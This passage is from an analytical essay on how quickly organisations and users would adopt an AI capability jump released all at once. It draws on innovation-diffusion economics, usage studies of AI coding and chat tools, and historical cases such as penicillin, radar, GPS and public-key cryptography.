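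In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches explained the slopes mainly by profit. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, but a 20% increase adds ten bushels to an acre that yields 50 and only four to an acre that yields 20. Farmers switched fastest where they gained the most bushels per acre and where the average farm grew a lot of corn. In the fastest areas, around Iowa, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in about four years, compared with eight years in an area with half that slope.

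Griliches offered two reasons why a larger advantage speeds adoption. People respond faster to a larger reward, and they need less time to notice a larger difference. Elementary statistics makes the second reason more precise. If yields vary at random from field to field, the number of trials needed to detect a difference falls with the square of its size, so a seed with twice the advantage needs about a quarter as many trials. This supports the view that a capability jump would shorten the uptake delay. But almost no farmer planted the whole crop with hybrids on the first attempt, and each attempt took a growing season, however good the seed was. A company can test an AI system on last month's paperwork in a few days, though it may need much longer to discover rare, expensive errors.

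The starting dates had a different cause. Hybrid corn was a method for breeding better seed, and breeders had to apply it separately in each locality. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. For years, Southern farmers who seemed slow to adopt hybrid corn had no suitable seed to buy. If AI developers also have to work on each field separately, as some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected, adoption would start at different times in different fields, even after a single release.

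The corn study compared places that gained different amounts from similar improvements in seed, so it did not compare small improvements with large ones. Griliches acknowledged that the places with poor corn also tended to have poor farmers, so some of the effect attributed to profit may be due to education or wealth. He did find slow adoption on the western edge of the Corn Belt, where the land was bad for corn but the people were not especially poor. Years later, Griliches was still not entirely happy with modeling adoption as a function of time, and recalled that an appendix to his thesis had made the rate of adoption depend directly on profitability.

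Seed is cheap to try, unlike most of the 12 innovations that the economist Edwin Mansfield studied in 1961. They came from coal mining, steel, brewing and the railroads, and Stokey notes that all but one involved buying heavy equipment. Half of the large firms in an industry had adopted after anything from 0.9 to 15 years, with an average of 7.8. Mansfield explained the speed of adoption, b, with an equation of the form

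b = c + απ − βS

where c is a constant for each industry and α and β are both positive. S is the initial investment as a share of the firm's assets. Profitability, π, is the payback period that firms in the industry demand divided by the payback period that the innovation achieves. If firms want their money back within four years and a machine pays for itself in two, π is 2.

According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, profitability and capital cost typically explain about nine tenths of the variation in how fast innovations spread. This fit is less impressive than it sounds because Mansfield estimated four industry constants and two coefficients from only 12 innovations. One of the innovations, tin cans, noticeably affects the estimates, although Stokey reports that leaving it out does not change their signs.

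Mansfield's equation can help analyse a jump that raises both a technology's benefit and its integration cost, the money, time and effort needed to fit it into an organisation. For a given benefit, a higher integration cost raises S and lengthens the payback period, which lowers π. A firm with $10 million in assets might want its money back within three years. An early AI system costs $100,000 to integrate and saves $50,000 a year, so it pays for itself in two years. A far better system saves $500,000 a year but costs $1 million to integrate, because the firm has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff. The payback period is still two years, so π is unchanged, but S rises from 1% of the firm's assets to 10%. The equation implies that such firms would adopt the better system more slowly, even though it saves them ten times as much each year.

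If the better system cost only $300,000 to integrate, it would pay for itself in about seven months, and firms would probably adopt it faster unless they were very reluctant to risk 3% of their assets. The effect on adoption speed therefore depends on whether the benefit grows sufficiently faster than the integration cost. A system that can do some of its own integration could lower that cost, which no steel mill could do.

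Adoption faces obstacles besides money. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* adds that an innovation spreads more slowly if it requires new knowledge, new behaviour or joint effort by several organisations. A jump large enough to change who does what in a firm would probably require all three. Firms also take a long time to finish adopting an innovation. Metcalfe cites Mansfield's study of 30 railroads that changed from steam to diesel locomotives, in which more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change and 10% took over 14.

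Mansfield found that firms that start late tend to replace their old methods faster than early starters did. This may not carry over to a one-step release, even though everybody starts later than they would in a staged one. The late starters in Mansfield's industries could watch the early ones, hire their staff and buy equipment that others had already tested. On the day of a one-step release, the only earlier users to learn from are inside the developer's own company.

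A rival explanation of slow diffusion is more favourable to a jump. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, Paul David, the historian of electrification, argues that potential users differ in size, costs and existing equipment, so a new technology is often worth having for only some of them at first. Adoption would therefore be gradual even if everyone knew all about the technology. Suppose a system costs a firm $200,000 to install and brings $1,000 a year for each employee, and firms want their money back in two years. Only firms with at least 100 employees will buy it. If the benefit rises to $5,000, the threshold falls to 20 employees. A staged release lowers the threshold gradually, and adoption follows it, whereas a one-step release gives all the firms between the old and new thresholds a reason to buy on the same day.

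Tractors fit this explanation fairly well. American farmers could buy them from 1910 but kept many of their horses for decades. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* shows that the delay can be explained without ignorance or institutional resistance. Tractors kept improving, and, more importantly, horses needed more labour, so they became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. Stokey adds that the quality-adjusted price of tractors fell most sharply before 1920, yet this did not lead to widespread adoption. A big improvement in tractors was therefore not enough to displace horses while horses remained cheap to use.

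### Waiting for the next version

Buyers may also put off a purchase that is already worth making because they expect something better soon. Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1983) that expectations about future improvements are an important and neglected influence on when firms adopt. A firm's choice that seems irrational may be sensible given those expectations. Weiss found empirical support for this idea in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (1994). David concludes that a government policy that speeds up innovation can slow down adoption, because firms fear that whatever they buy will soon be obsolete.

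A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Let a firm spend C to integrate the current version and gain a per year from it, and let the next version arrive in τ years. Assume that the firm will switch to the next version anyway and that none of the integration work carries over. Buying now then brings aτ before the switch and costs C, so the firm should buy now only if

aτ > C, or τ > C/a

The ratio C/a is the payback period. The firm should wait if the next version will arrive before the current one has paid for itself. The quality of the next version does not matter, as long as it is good enough to make the firm switch.

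Someone who pays a small monthly fee for a chatbot has almost no reason to wait for a better model. A hospital that would spend $200,000 to connect an AI system to its records, and would save $50,000 a year by doing so, would need four years to recover the cost. AI companies release new models far more often than that, so the hospital would wait, possibly through several versions. If some of the integration work or the staff's skill carried over to the next version, the hospital could justify buying sooner.

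If a large jump in capability raises the savings to $500,000 a year at the same integration cost, the new system pays for itself in about five months, and the hospital should buy it even if the next version is only six months away. If the integration cost also rises tenfold, the payback period is four years again, and the hospital has the same reason to wait as before.

Mahajan and Muller (1996), in *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, extended the Bass model to study when a firm should introduce its next generation of a product. Their "now or at maturity" rule is to release it as soon as it is available or wait until the market for the previous one has matured. The choice depends on the sizes of the two markets, the profit margins, how fast customers adopt and switch, and how heavily the firm discounts future income. Applied to four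 generations of IBM mainframes, the rule suggests that IBM introduced two of them, the 360 and 370 families, too late. Under this rule, an AI company can have a commercial reason to withhold a better model while its current one is still winning customers. But the rule is meant to maximize the seller's profit, and the most profitable release date may not be the one that leads to wide use soonest.

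If a jump is kept secret, buyers don't know to wait for it, so more firms buy the older versions before the release. On release day, no customers have saved their budgets for the new system, and many firms have just paid to integrate one that is now out of date. Money already spent should not affect their next decision, but having a working system reduces what they gain by switching. Mansfield tested whether adoption was slower when it would make durable equipment obsolete. The effect was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant.

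The secrecy would have to be nearly complete, because rumours of a much better model inside an AI company could make firms delay adoption even if they didn't know how long to wait. After the release, customers who have seen one large jump arrive without warning also have reason to suspect that the developer is already working on another, and those with long payback periods may hold off again.

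## Whether experience with earlier versions speeds adoption of later ones

When a system is released all at once, users get no practice on weaker versions of it. This would slow adoption only if what they would have learned from those versions still applied to the final one. Experience can also slow adoption, since people who are good at using an old version have a reason to stay with it.

### What people learn only by using a technology

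Nathan Rosenberg, whose work on expectations explains why firms wait for the next version, also wrote about "learning by using", the knowledge about a technology that people gain only by operating it in real conditions. It differs from learning by doing, in which a manufacturer gets better at making the product.

The main example in Rosenberg's *Inside the Black Box* (1983) is aircraft. Engineers can calculate much about a new airliner before it flies, but not exactly how its parts will wear over thousands of flights. Airlines therefore begin by inspecting and overhauling engines often. As their records grow, they learn which parts last and can service those less often. After a jet engine has been in use for a decade, maintaining it may cost only 30% of what it did at the start.

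Airlines can benefit from that knowledge of how to operate an engine without changing the engine. Other lessons from service lead to design changes. For example, once years of flying had shown how much an aircraft's wings and engines could bear, manufacturers could lengthen the fuselage and fit more seats.

An AI developer that keeps a model secret can still gain some design knowledge from its own staff's use of the model. Operating knowledge is harder to get in advance because the people who do the work have to learn it by using the model. A clinic, for example, has to find out for itself which notes a doctor must reread, so a lack of operating knowledge mostly lengthens the reorganisation delay. Some of this learning takes time however good the model is. An accounting firm can't find out in a day whether staff who come to trust the results will stop reading them carefully.

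None of this shows how much operating knowledge survives a change of version. Production data for the Lockheed L-1011 airliner suggest that only some of it may. Lockheed's experience building one generation of the aircraft carried over incompletely to the next, and the company also forgot part of what it had learned. Those data concern the people who built the aircraft, though, rather than the airlines that flew it.

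### When experts stay with the old version

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, built a model in which expertise carries over only partly. The user of version n has to choose a setting, z, which could stand for anything adjustable, such as how much detail to put in an instruction. The ideal setting, y, varies from task to task around an average that the user does not know at first. Output is

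γⁿ[1 − (y − z)²]

where γ is greater than 1 and measures how much better each version is than the last. The user does best by setting z to the best available guess of the average, which gives an expected output of

γⁿ(1 − x − s)

Here x is the user's uncertainty about the average, and s is the random variation between tasks, which practice does not remove. In each period of use, the user sees one more value of y, which reduces x to xs/(x + s).

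If the user moves up by k versions, x becomes

αᵏx + σ²(1 − αᵏ)/(1 − α)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely each version resembles the last, while σ² is the new uncertainty that each version introduces. For an expert, whose x is close to zero, the second term matters most, and it grows with k, so the user loses more expertise in a bigger leap.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each version is 20% better than the last, s is 0.05, α is 0.5 and σ² is 0.2. An expert knows the current version perfectly, so x = 0. A beginner has x = 0.4, which stays the same after a leap of any size because a beginner has no expertise to lose. If a perfect user of the current version could produce 100 units with no random variation, the expert and the beginner can expect the following output in their first period.

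| Choice | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the current version | 95 | 55 |
| Move up one version | 90 | 66 |
| Move up two versions | 94 | 79 |
| Move up three versions | 104 | 95 |

The beginner switches to the next version when it is offered, but the expert does not. After one period of practice, the beginner's uncertainty falls to about 0.04 and output rises to about 109, which is more than the expert produces with the old version. Jovanovic and Nyarko call this overtaking. In their model, a skilled person may stick with one technology forever while a less skilled person keeps switching and improving.

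The expert's refusal is rational only if the next period is all that counts. An expert who looked one period further ahead would accept 90 now to produce 109 later. Real organisations are often somewhere in between. A law firm in the middle of a trial has good reason to put off learning new software, but less reason once the trial ends.

The bottom row matters most for a capability jump. The expert turns down an improvement of one or two versions but accepts three at once, even though the larger leap destroys more expertise, because in this example quality keeps multiplying while uncertainty can never rise above 0.4. If each version were only 10% better than the last, the expert would accept only a leap of at least six versions. Experts who would ignore a small improvement can thus be persuaded to adopt a big enough one, provided that it doesn't make the system much harder to use.

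With the same numbers, practice on the intermediate versions helps for one period and makes almost no difference after that. Suppose another expert moves up one version per period and so reaches the third version with two periods of relevant practice. That person produces about 126 units in the first period on the third version, compared with 104 for someone who goes straight to it. One period later, both produce about 157, because both learn quickly once they are using the final version. The length of a period depends on the work. Someone who drafts emails might learn the best setting in an afternoon, while a hospital checking whether patients discharged under a new procedure come back sick may need months to see one result.

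In the model, quality and unfamiliarity increase together, one version at a time, so a user cannot get a much better system that works the same way as the old one. This is an important limitation for AI, because a new language model often appears behind the same text box as its predecessor, and people can type the same request into it. In the model's terms, γ can be large while σ² is close to zero, in which case nobody has a reason to keep using the old version.

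Practice can matter within a single technology. In *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) fitted a similar model to real records of how people and firms improved, and noted that researchers had found huge gains from experience in some activities. Those gains come from staying with one process, though, so they are weak evidence of how much skill would carry over after a large change to another.

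### Skills that belong to one vintage

*Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) assumes that each vintage of a technology, meaning the version that first appeared in a given year, requires its own skills. People learn these skills by working with that vintage when they are young. Later they can either use what they know or start again as beginners on a newer vintage.

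Beginners and veterans are also more productive together than apart. An old technology with many veterans can therefore be a good choice for a beginner, even when a better technology exists. Because young people keep joining old technologies, a new vintage doesn't take over at once. Few people use it when it appears, and the number of users peaks some time later and then declines.

In Chari and Hopenhayn's model, faster technical change leads to faster diffusion, because skill in an old version of a technology loses its value sooner and so more people choose recent versions. This result may not apply to a secret capability jump, because it comes from comparing economies in which progress is steady and everyone expects it to continue at the same rate. A secret jump would surprise people who had already chosen which skills to learn.

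If skills did not transfer between versions, a one-step release would waste less effort than a staged one. Practice on the intermediate versions would not help with the final one, and each intermediate version would gain experienced users, who would attract newcomers to it and slow the move to the next. The case for a staged release therefore depends on how far skills carry over, which is an empirical question.

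### Experienced and new users of language models

Anthropic (2026), in the *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index report, compared users who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using a sample of a million conversations from one week in February 2026. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude.

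Experienced users might bring easier tasks, so the researchers compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a particular company. The gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 when they also accounted for the model, the type of use and the user's country.

These comparisons account for what people ask for, but not fully for who they are. The first people to sign up may have been more technical. People who got little out of Claude may also have left, and Anthropic can't observe them. Suppose half of new users succeed 60% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and nobody ever improves. New users then have an average success rate of 55%. If the less successful half leaves within six months, the remaining users succeed 60% of the time, which creates a 5-point gap without any learning. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report*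 (2026) even uses time since signing up as a rough measure of a person's enthusiasm for AI, which is a difference between users that these comparisons would need to rule out.

If the gap does reflect learning, the timing suggests that some of it carried over between models. One of Anthropic's leading models had come out only three months before the sample, and its successor came out during the sample week, so the experienced users had done much of their practice on older models. But those models were similar to the newer ones, and 4 points is a small gain for six months or more of experience. The gap is weak evidence about how users would fare if they skipped several generations.

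Programmers' use of Claude Code changes more visibly with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as beginners checking every action beforehand, while experienced users let the tool work and step in when something goes wrong. Here too, people who reach 750 sessions are probably unusual. Still, the change is gradual, which fits the idea that trust takes time to build.

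The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, which suggests that it did not depend only on the model's ability. The study could not determine how much of it came from users' growing trust, product improvements or more ambitious projects. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

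Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than knowledge of the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. Novices' sessions succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Most of the gain was between novice and intermediate.

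People would keep this kind of expertise after a one-step release. The accountant knows the rules of reconciliation whether or not the public ever saw the intermediate models. However, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and it judged expertise partly by who corrected whom. A session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of expertise.

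Experiments avoid some of these problems, but the best-known ones measure experience in a job rather than with AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to AI Native Landscape, an online guide to AI research, workers with less than two months in the job became 34% more productive, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The assistant had learned the methods of expert workers and suggested them to beginners. Beginners also gain more than experts in the table above, but there it is because experts lose skill by switching to a new technology. The experts in this study kept their skill, and gained little because they already knew most of what the assistant could tell them.

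In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Expertise in programming does not guarantee skill with a particular AI tool. The sample was small, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Neither experiment varied how much practice people had with AI. To measure how much a staged release helps, researchers would have to give a randomly chosen group an older model, keep it from the others for several months, and then give everyone a much better model. If the first group did better for only a week or two, the practice people miss in an all-at-once release would matter little. Training one group to write instructions for the model would be a cheaper test, but it would leave out what people learn only by using a system in their own work.

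The same tool can speed up some people's work much more than others'. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that, over one month, Claude Code made seven of METR's technical staff between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. METR thinks these figures are probably too high, and the seven people were doing different work, so the range doesn't measure skill. But it is consistent with skill mattering more than Anthropic's 4 points suggest.

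### Old habits and easier tools

Practice on a weak model can teach people habits that are wrong for a strong one, such as checking every answer. Suppose that checking an answer takes five minutes and an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 5% of answers contain errors. A user who learned to check everything when the error rate was 20% would waste time doing the same with a model whose error rate is 1%.

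The old habit of checking every answer tends to fade, because the user can see that the errors have stopped. After about 60 correct answers in a row, the user can be roughly 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. This takes much longer when mistakes are serious. If an error would lose the user 10,000 minutes, the error rate has to be below 0.05% before they should stop checking, and establishing that takes about 6,000 correct answers. In this case the old habit does no harm, because even the user of a better model should keep checking for a long time.

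Habits are a bigger obstacle to adoption when they keep people from finding out what a new model can do. Someone who always splits a report into ten small requests never discovers that the new model could write the whole thing. Someone who decided in 2024 that AI was no good at contracts may not ask it about contracts again. News of an enormous jump might give these people a reason to try again, which a series of small improvements might never do. People who start with the new model don't have these habits, but they also don't know where it tends to fail.

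Anthropic's records do not show that habits formed on earlier models have done much harm so far. In the February sample, Anthropic found that experienced users were less likely than new ones to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work through it in several rounds. This could be a habit left over from weaker models, but those users also succeeded more often. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers studied about 250,000 Claude conversations in the spring of 2026 and found that going back and forth was often productive because it made people clarify what they wanted. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users delegate more than new ones. It would be hard to explain both patterns by saying that people who learned on weaker models trust AI too little.

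A more capable model may also take less skill to use. It can ask a clarifying question about a vague request where a weaker model would guess, and it can detect its own mistakes. METR is comparing Claude Code sessions from before and after the release of a new model, using a sample from April and May 2026 described in Anthropic's appendix to the same report (2026). Early results suggest that newer models save users considerably more time than older ones. Since the sample covers at most two months, users seem to have benefited from the new model without much retraining. However, Claude estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI, and the new model was only one step ahead of the old one.

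If models were replacing users' judgment altogether, the advantage of knowing the task should shrink as the models improved. Anthropic proposes this test but does not report such a decline. A related gap in success, between people in software jobs and people in other jobs, stayed at about five percentage points from October 2025 to April 2026. Better models helped both groups succeed more often but did not noticeably make up for a lack of background.

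Products can be designed to do some of what users would otherwise learn to do through practice. Anthropic found that people gave the same Claude model more freedom in Claude Code than in the chat service. For a blog post or article, the median chat conversation had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The two products attract different people, but a tool that takes a goal and works on it independently gives users less opportunity to split work into pieces out of habit.

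In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for a setting that experienced programmers had slowly learned to adjust for themselves. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that new sessions on several plans would let the tool act without asking permission for each step, while a separate classifier checks its actions. New users on those plans now start with a degree of freedom that earlier users took hundreds of sessions to grant. A developer could include such a setting in a one-step release and shorten the learning period for individuals and small teams. Large organisations may be slower to accept it. Anthropic left the new mode off by default for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change.

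## Technologies that matured in secret military programmes

In peacetime, civilians usually see some of a technology's crude early versions before a good one arrives. Military secrecy has occasionally hidden those versions, so the first one civilians received had already been improved for years. These cases are the closest historical match for an AI capability jump released all at once. Five well-known examples are penicillin, radar, laser guide stars for telescopes, the Global Positioning System (GPS) and public-key cryptography. None was kept completely secret, and civilians adopted them at very different speeds.

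### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928 and published his findings the next year, but for more than a decade nobody could produce much of it. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes how a team at Oxford grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In February 1941 the team treated its first patient, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days but died after the supply ran out.

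That summer, two of the Oxford scientists asked American companies and officials for help with production. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling, raised the yield tenfold. They also found a more productive strain of the mould on a cantaloupe from a local market. Companies learned to grow the mould throughout a deep tank instead of on the surface of a liquid, and Pfizer opened the first large plant of this kind in March 1944. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

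The authorities released penicillin in stages. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public*, only 22 specialists received it for clinical tests in 1942 and the first half of 1943. The War Production Board let hospitals buy limited amounts from May 1944 and allowed normal sales from March 1945. By then a medical journal had published the results of trials on 500 patients, nearly all of them soldiers, so doctors could read about suitable doses.

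Officials had tried to limit publicity about penicillin, partly because they thought it cruel to raise hopes of a drug that few could have, but by the summer of 1943 newspapers had made it famous. Families wrote to President Roosevelt begging for it. Doctors had to change very little about how they worked, since they already diagnosed infections and prescribed drugs for them. The uptake delay was therefore close to zero, and supply determined how fast penicillin spread. The price of a dose fell from $20 in July 1943 to 55 cents three years later, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, and output in 1949 was about 20 times that of 1945. By 1950, industry analysts quoted in *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* estimated American antibiotic sales at $250 million, ahead of vitamins, sulfonamides and hormones.

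Knowing that penicillin worked was of little use without the means to make it. British doctors had known about the drug at least as long as American doctors, but the British public could not buy it until June 1946, because the British chemical industry had been busy with the war and most companies adopted deep tanks only after it ended. In occupied France, the Pasteur Institute had Fleming's strain and began trying to produce penicillin in 1942. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that the French made enough for only about 30 patients before the war ended.

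Government support, rather than secrecy, helped penicillin spread quickly. The government paid for trials, gave manufacturers priority for building materials, and built some of the plants itself. It had dealt with most of the product delay before the drug reached pharmacies. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) describes the drug companies involved as reluctant collaborators. At a meeting in October 1941, three of the four companies present would not commit to sharing information. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, was dissatisfied in 1943 with how little manufacturing knowledge the companies had passed on, and Albert Elder, who coordinated production, later wrote that a free exchange would have made progress faster.

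### Radar and the microwave oven

The cavity magnetron is a vacuum tube that produces microwaves powerful enough for a radar set that fits in an aircraft. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran one at the University of Birmingham in February 1940, and Britain gave the design to the United States that autumn. Radar itself was much less of a secret among governments. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) describes separate British, German and American efforts that had begun before the war.

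Knowledge of radar became public soon after the war. The main American radar laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, closed at the end of 1945 and published its findings in 28 volumes. Shipowners could buy radar sets by 1946, and American air traffic controllers began to use radar routinely in 1952. These customers needed to locate large objects in the dark or in fog, as the armed forces did, and could afford similar equipment.

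The same tube, the magnetron, took decades to reach home kitchens. According to IEEE Spectrum, Percy Spencer, a researcher at the radar manufacturer Raytheon, noticed that a chocolate bar in his pocket had melted near a magnetron. Raytheon launched a microwave oven in 1947 at about $5,000. The prototype was nearly two metres tall, weighed 340 kilograms and needed water cooling. Restaurants bought a few. A home version followed in 1955 for $1,295, but it needed a 220-volt supply and sold badly. In 1967, Amana, which Raytheon had bought, offered a $495 countertop oven that ran on ordinary household current.

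Only 4% of American households had a microwave oven by 1976. The share reached roughly 25% in 1986 and 90% in 1997 (83% by another estimate), when the average price was about $200. Sales grew faster than ownership, and in 1975 Americans already bought more microwave ovens than gas ovens (Marsh, 2022). It takes many years of good sales to put a durable appliance in most homes.

By 1945 the magnetron was a mature radar component, but it was far from ready for a household appliance. Gizmodo reports that the tube alone still cost $500 to manufacture in 1949, more than the price of an entire countertop microwave oven in 1967. An air force might pay that much to find submarines at night, but a family would not pay it to heat food. Wartime engineers had had no reason to make the tube cheap, so most of the wait for a household oven was a product delay that began after the technology's release.

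A similar gap could open for AI if a company spent years perfecting a model for its own research and had no reason to make it cheap enough for a small clinic to afford.

### Laser guide stars

Moving air blurs the view through a telescope on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects this by measuring how the air has distorted the light of a bright star and bending a thin mirror, hundreds of times a second, to cancel the distortion. Most objects astronomers want to look at have no bright enough star nearby. A laser can create an artificial star by lighting up a patch of the atmosphere, for example by making sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up glow.

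American military researchers developed laser guide stars from the early 1980s, largely to get sharp pictures of satellites and to aim lasers through the air. By 1989 a 1.5-metre telescope at the Starfire Optical Range in New Mexico could use one to sharpen its images. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, had published the same idea in 1985. The US government declassified much of the military work in May 1991.

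Astronomers understood the method, badly wanted sharper images and already had the telescopes. Even so, Lick Observatory in California did not get a sodium guide star working on its 3-metre telescope until 1996, and most of the world's largest telescopes followed only in the mid to late 2000s.

Military engineers had reduced the scientific uncertainty, but declassification gave observatories only their knowledge, not a finished product, and almost all of the integration cost remained. Each observatory had to obtain a powerful laser tuned to exactly the right colour, fit a flexible mirror to a one-of-a-kind telescope, write the control software and find staff to run the system. Lick got its laser from the nearby Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose engineers had worked on similar lasers for enriching uranium, but few observatories had such a laboratory nearby.

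### GPS

The US Defense Department approved GPS in 1973 and launched the first satellite in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver works out where it is by comparing signals from at least four of them. The system's existence was public, and surveyors were buying receivers by the early 1980s. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system once it was ready.

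From 1990 the US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, so a receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice at the start of May 2000, and typical errors fell overnight to between 10 and 20 metres.

This is the purest one-step release of the five. Every civilian receiver improved on the same night, without its owner having to buy, install or learn anything. New uses appeared almost at once. On 3 May, a man in Oregon hid a bucket in the woods and posted its coordinates online, and others soon went to find it. That started the hobby of geocaching, which would have been frustrating with position errors the length of a football pitch.

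But only people who already owned a receiver benefited that night, and most people had none. Satellite navigation became an everyday tool in cars and phones only in the later 2000s, after receiver chips had become cheap and companies had turned road maps into data. The better signal probably encouraged companies to invest in the chips and maps, but they still had to develop them.

The people who most needed accuracy had not waited for the government either. Surveyors, and ships near the American coast, used differential GPS, in which a station at a known location measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction. This removed most of the deliberate degradation, so for these users the release was more a convenience than a jump in accuracy. Something similar could happen with AI if the organisations that most wanted a missing capability had already built their own substitutes.

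### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out in 1970 that this was possible. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related way to agree on a key in 1974. The agency made little use of their work, which demanded a lot of computing for the time, and kept it secret until December 1997.

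Researchers outside GCHQ developed public-key cryptography without its secret work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented what was essentially Cocks's method in 1977. By the time GCHQ revealed that it had been first, web browsers were already using such methods to protect credit card numbers, so the announcement corrected the historical record but did not change anyone's software.

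GCHQ's lead over the public lasted only two to six years, depending on which step one counts. An AI company whose rivals were as close behind could not build up a large jump in secret for long, because a rival would release the same capability first.

The open version is also a useful comparison for the other cases because secrecy did not delay its spread. Diffie and Hellman published their idea, but it still took about 20 years to reach ordinary people, because few of them had networked computers with something worth protecting on them until then.

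### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The measured delay depends on the starting date chosen, so the table gives the main dates for each case. "Wide use" here means use by most of the people or organisations that could readily benefit, and deciding when a technology reached that point requires judgment.

| | First worked | Mature in military use | Release to civilians | First civilian product | Wide civilian use | Years from release to wide use |
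|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin (US) | 1928 | 1944 | 1944–45 | 1944–45 | Late 1940s | 1–4 |
| Radar for ships and air traffic | 1930s | 1940–45 | 1945 | 1946 | 1950s | 5–15 |
| Microwave oven | 1940 (magnetron) | 1940–45 (magnetron) | 1945 | 1947 | Late 1980s | Over 40 |
| Laser guide stars | Early 1980s | 1989 | 1991 | 1996 | Mid to late 2000s | About 15 |
| GPS | 1978 | 1995 | 1983 (promise), 2000 (full civilian accuracy) | Early 1980s | Late 2000s | 8–10 from 2000 |
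| Public-key cryptography | 1970–74 (GCHQ) | Little used | 1997 (GCHQ), 1976–77 (outsiders) | 1980s, from outsiders | Late 1990s | About 20 from 1976–77 |

Eager users were not enough to make a technology spread quickly. Astronomers wanted laser guide stars much as doctors wanted penicillin, and probably understood their new tool better. But doctors could send patients to a pharmacy, while each observatory had to assemble its own system from parts it could not buy off the shelf. Existing distribution also helps explain why GPS improved suddenly, since the satellites were already broadcasting to everyone with a receiver.

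Cost per user mattered at least as much. By 1949 a dose of penicillin cost less than ten cents, whereas the first microwave oven cost about $5,000 and a laser guide star could cost an observatory millions. The need for complementary equipment explains much of the remaining difference in how fast these technologies spread. Penicillin needed syringes, which every surgery had, but GPS needed digital maps before most drivers would want it, and public-key cryptography needed the internet.

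The size of an improvement made less difference by itself, and mattered mainly because it gave somebody a reason to pay for removing the other obstacles. Before penicillin, staphylococcal infections that reached the bloodstream killed about 80% of patients, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. The war gave the US government a further reason to act, and it looked into more than 175 companies and put 21 of them to work on production. No government had a comparable reason to hurry the microwave oven. A large AI capability jump might attract that kind of effort if it cured diseases or won wars, but one that only made accounting cheaper would have to rely on ordinary customers.

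These cases can't support a precise estimate for AI, because there are only five and people remember them because they succeeded. Sampat describes a pneumococcal vaccine that also came out of the wartime programme. The market for some of the new vaccines was limited after the war, and antibiotics may have shrunk it further for this one. A fair sample would include more technologies like this, which matured under military sponsorship and then hardly spread.

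These cases also differ from AI in two ways, which have opposite effects on the comparison. Apart from cryptography, they all involved physical goods that somebody had to manufacture, whereas a company can copy a finished AI model almost for free, although it still needs enough computers to serve its customers. The history therefore probably overstates the product delay for AI. On the other hand, people outside the programmes knew something about each technology before its release. Doctors had read about penicillin, sailors had used GPS and astronomers had read Foy and Labeyrie. Without such preparation, people might take longer to find uses for a new AI system.

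### Evidence from patent secrecy orders

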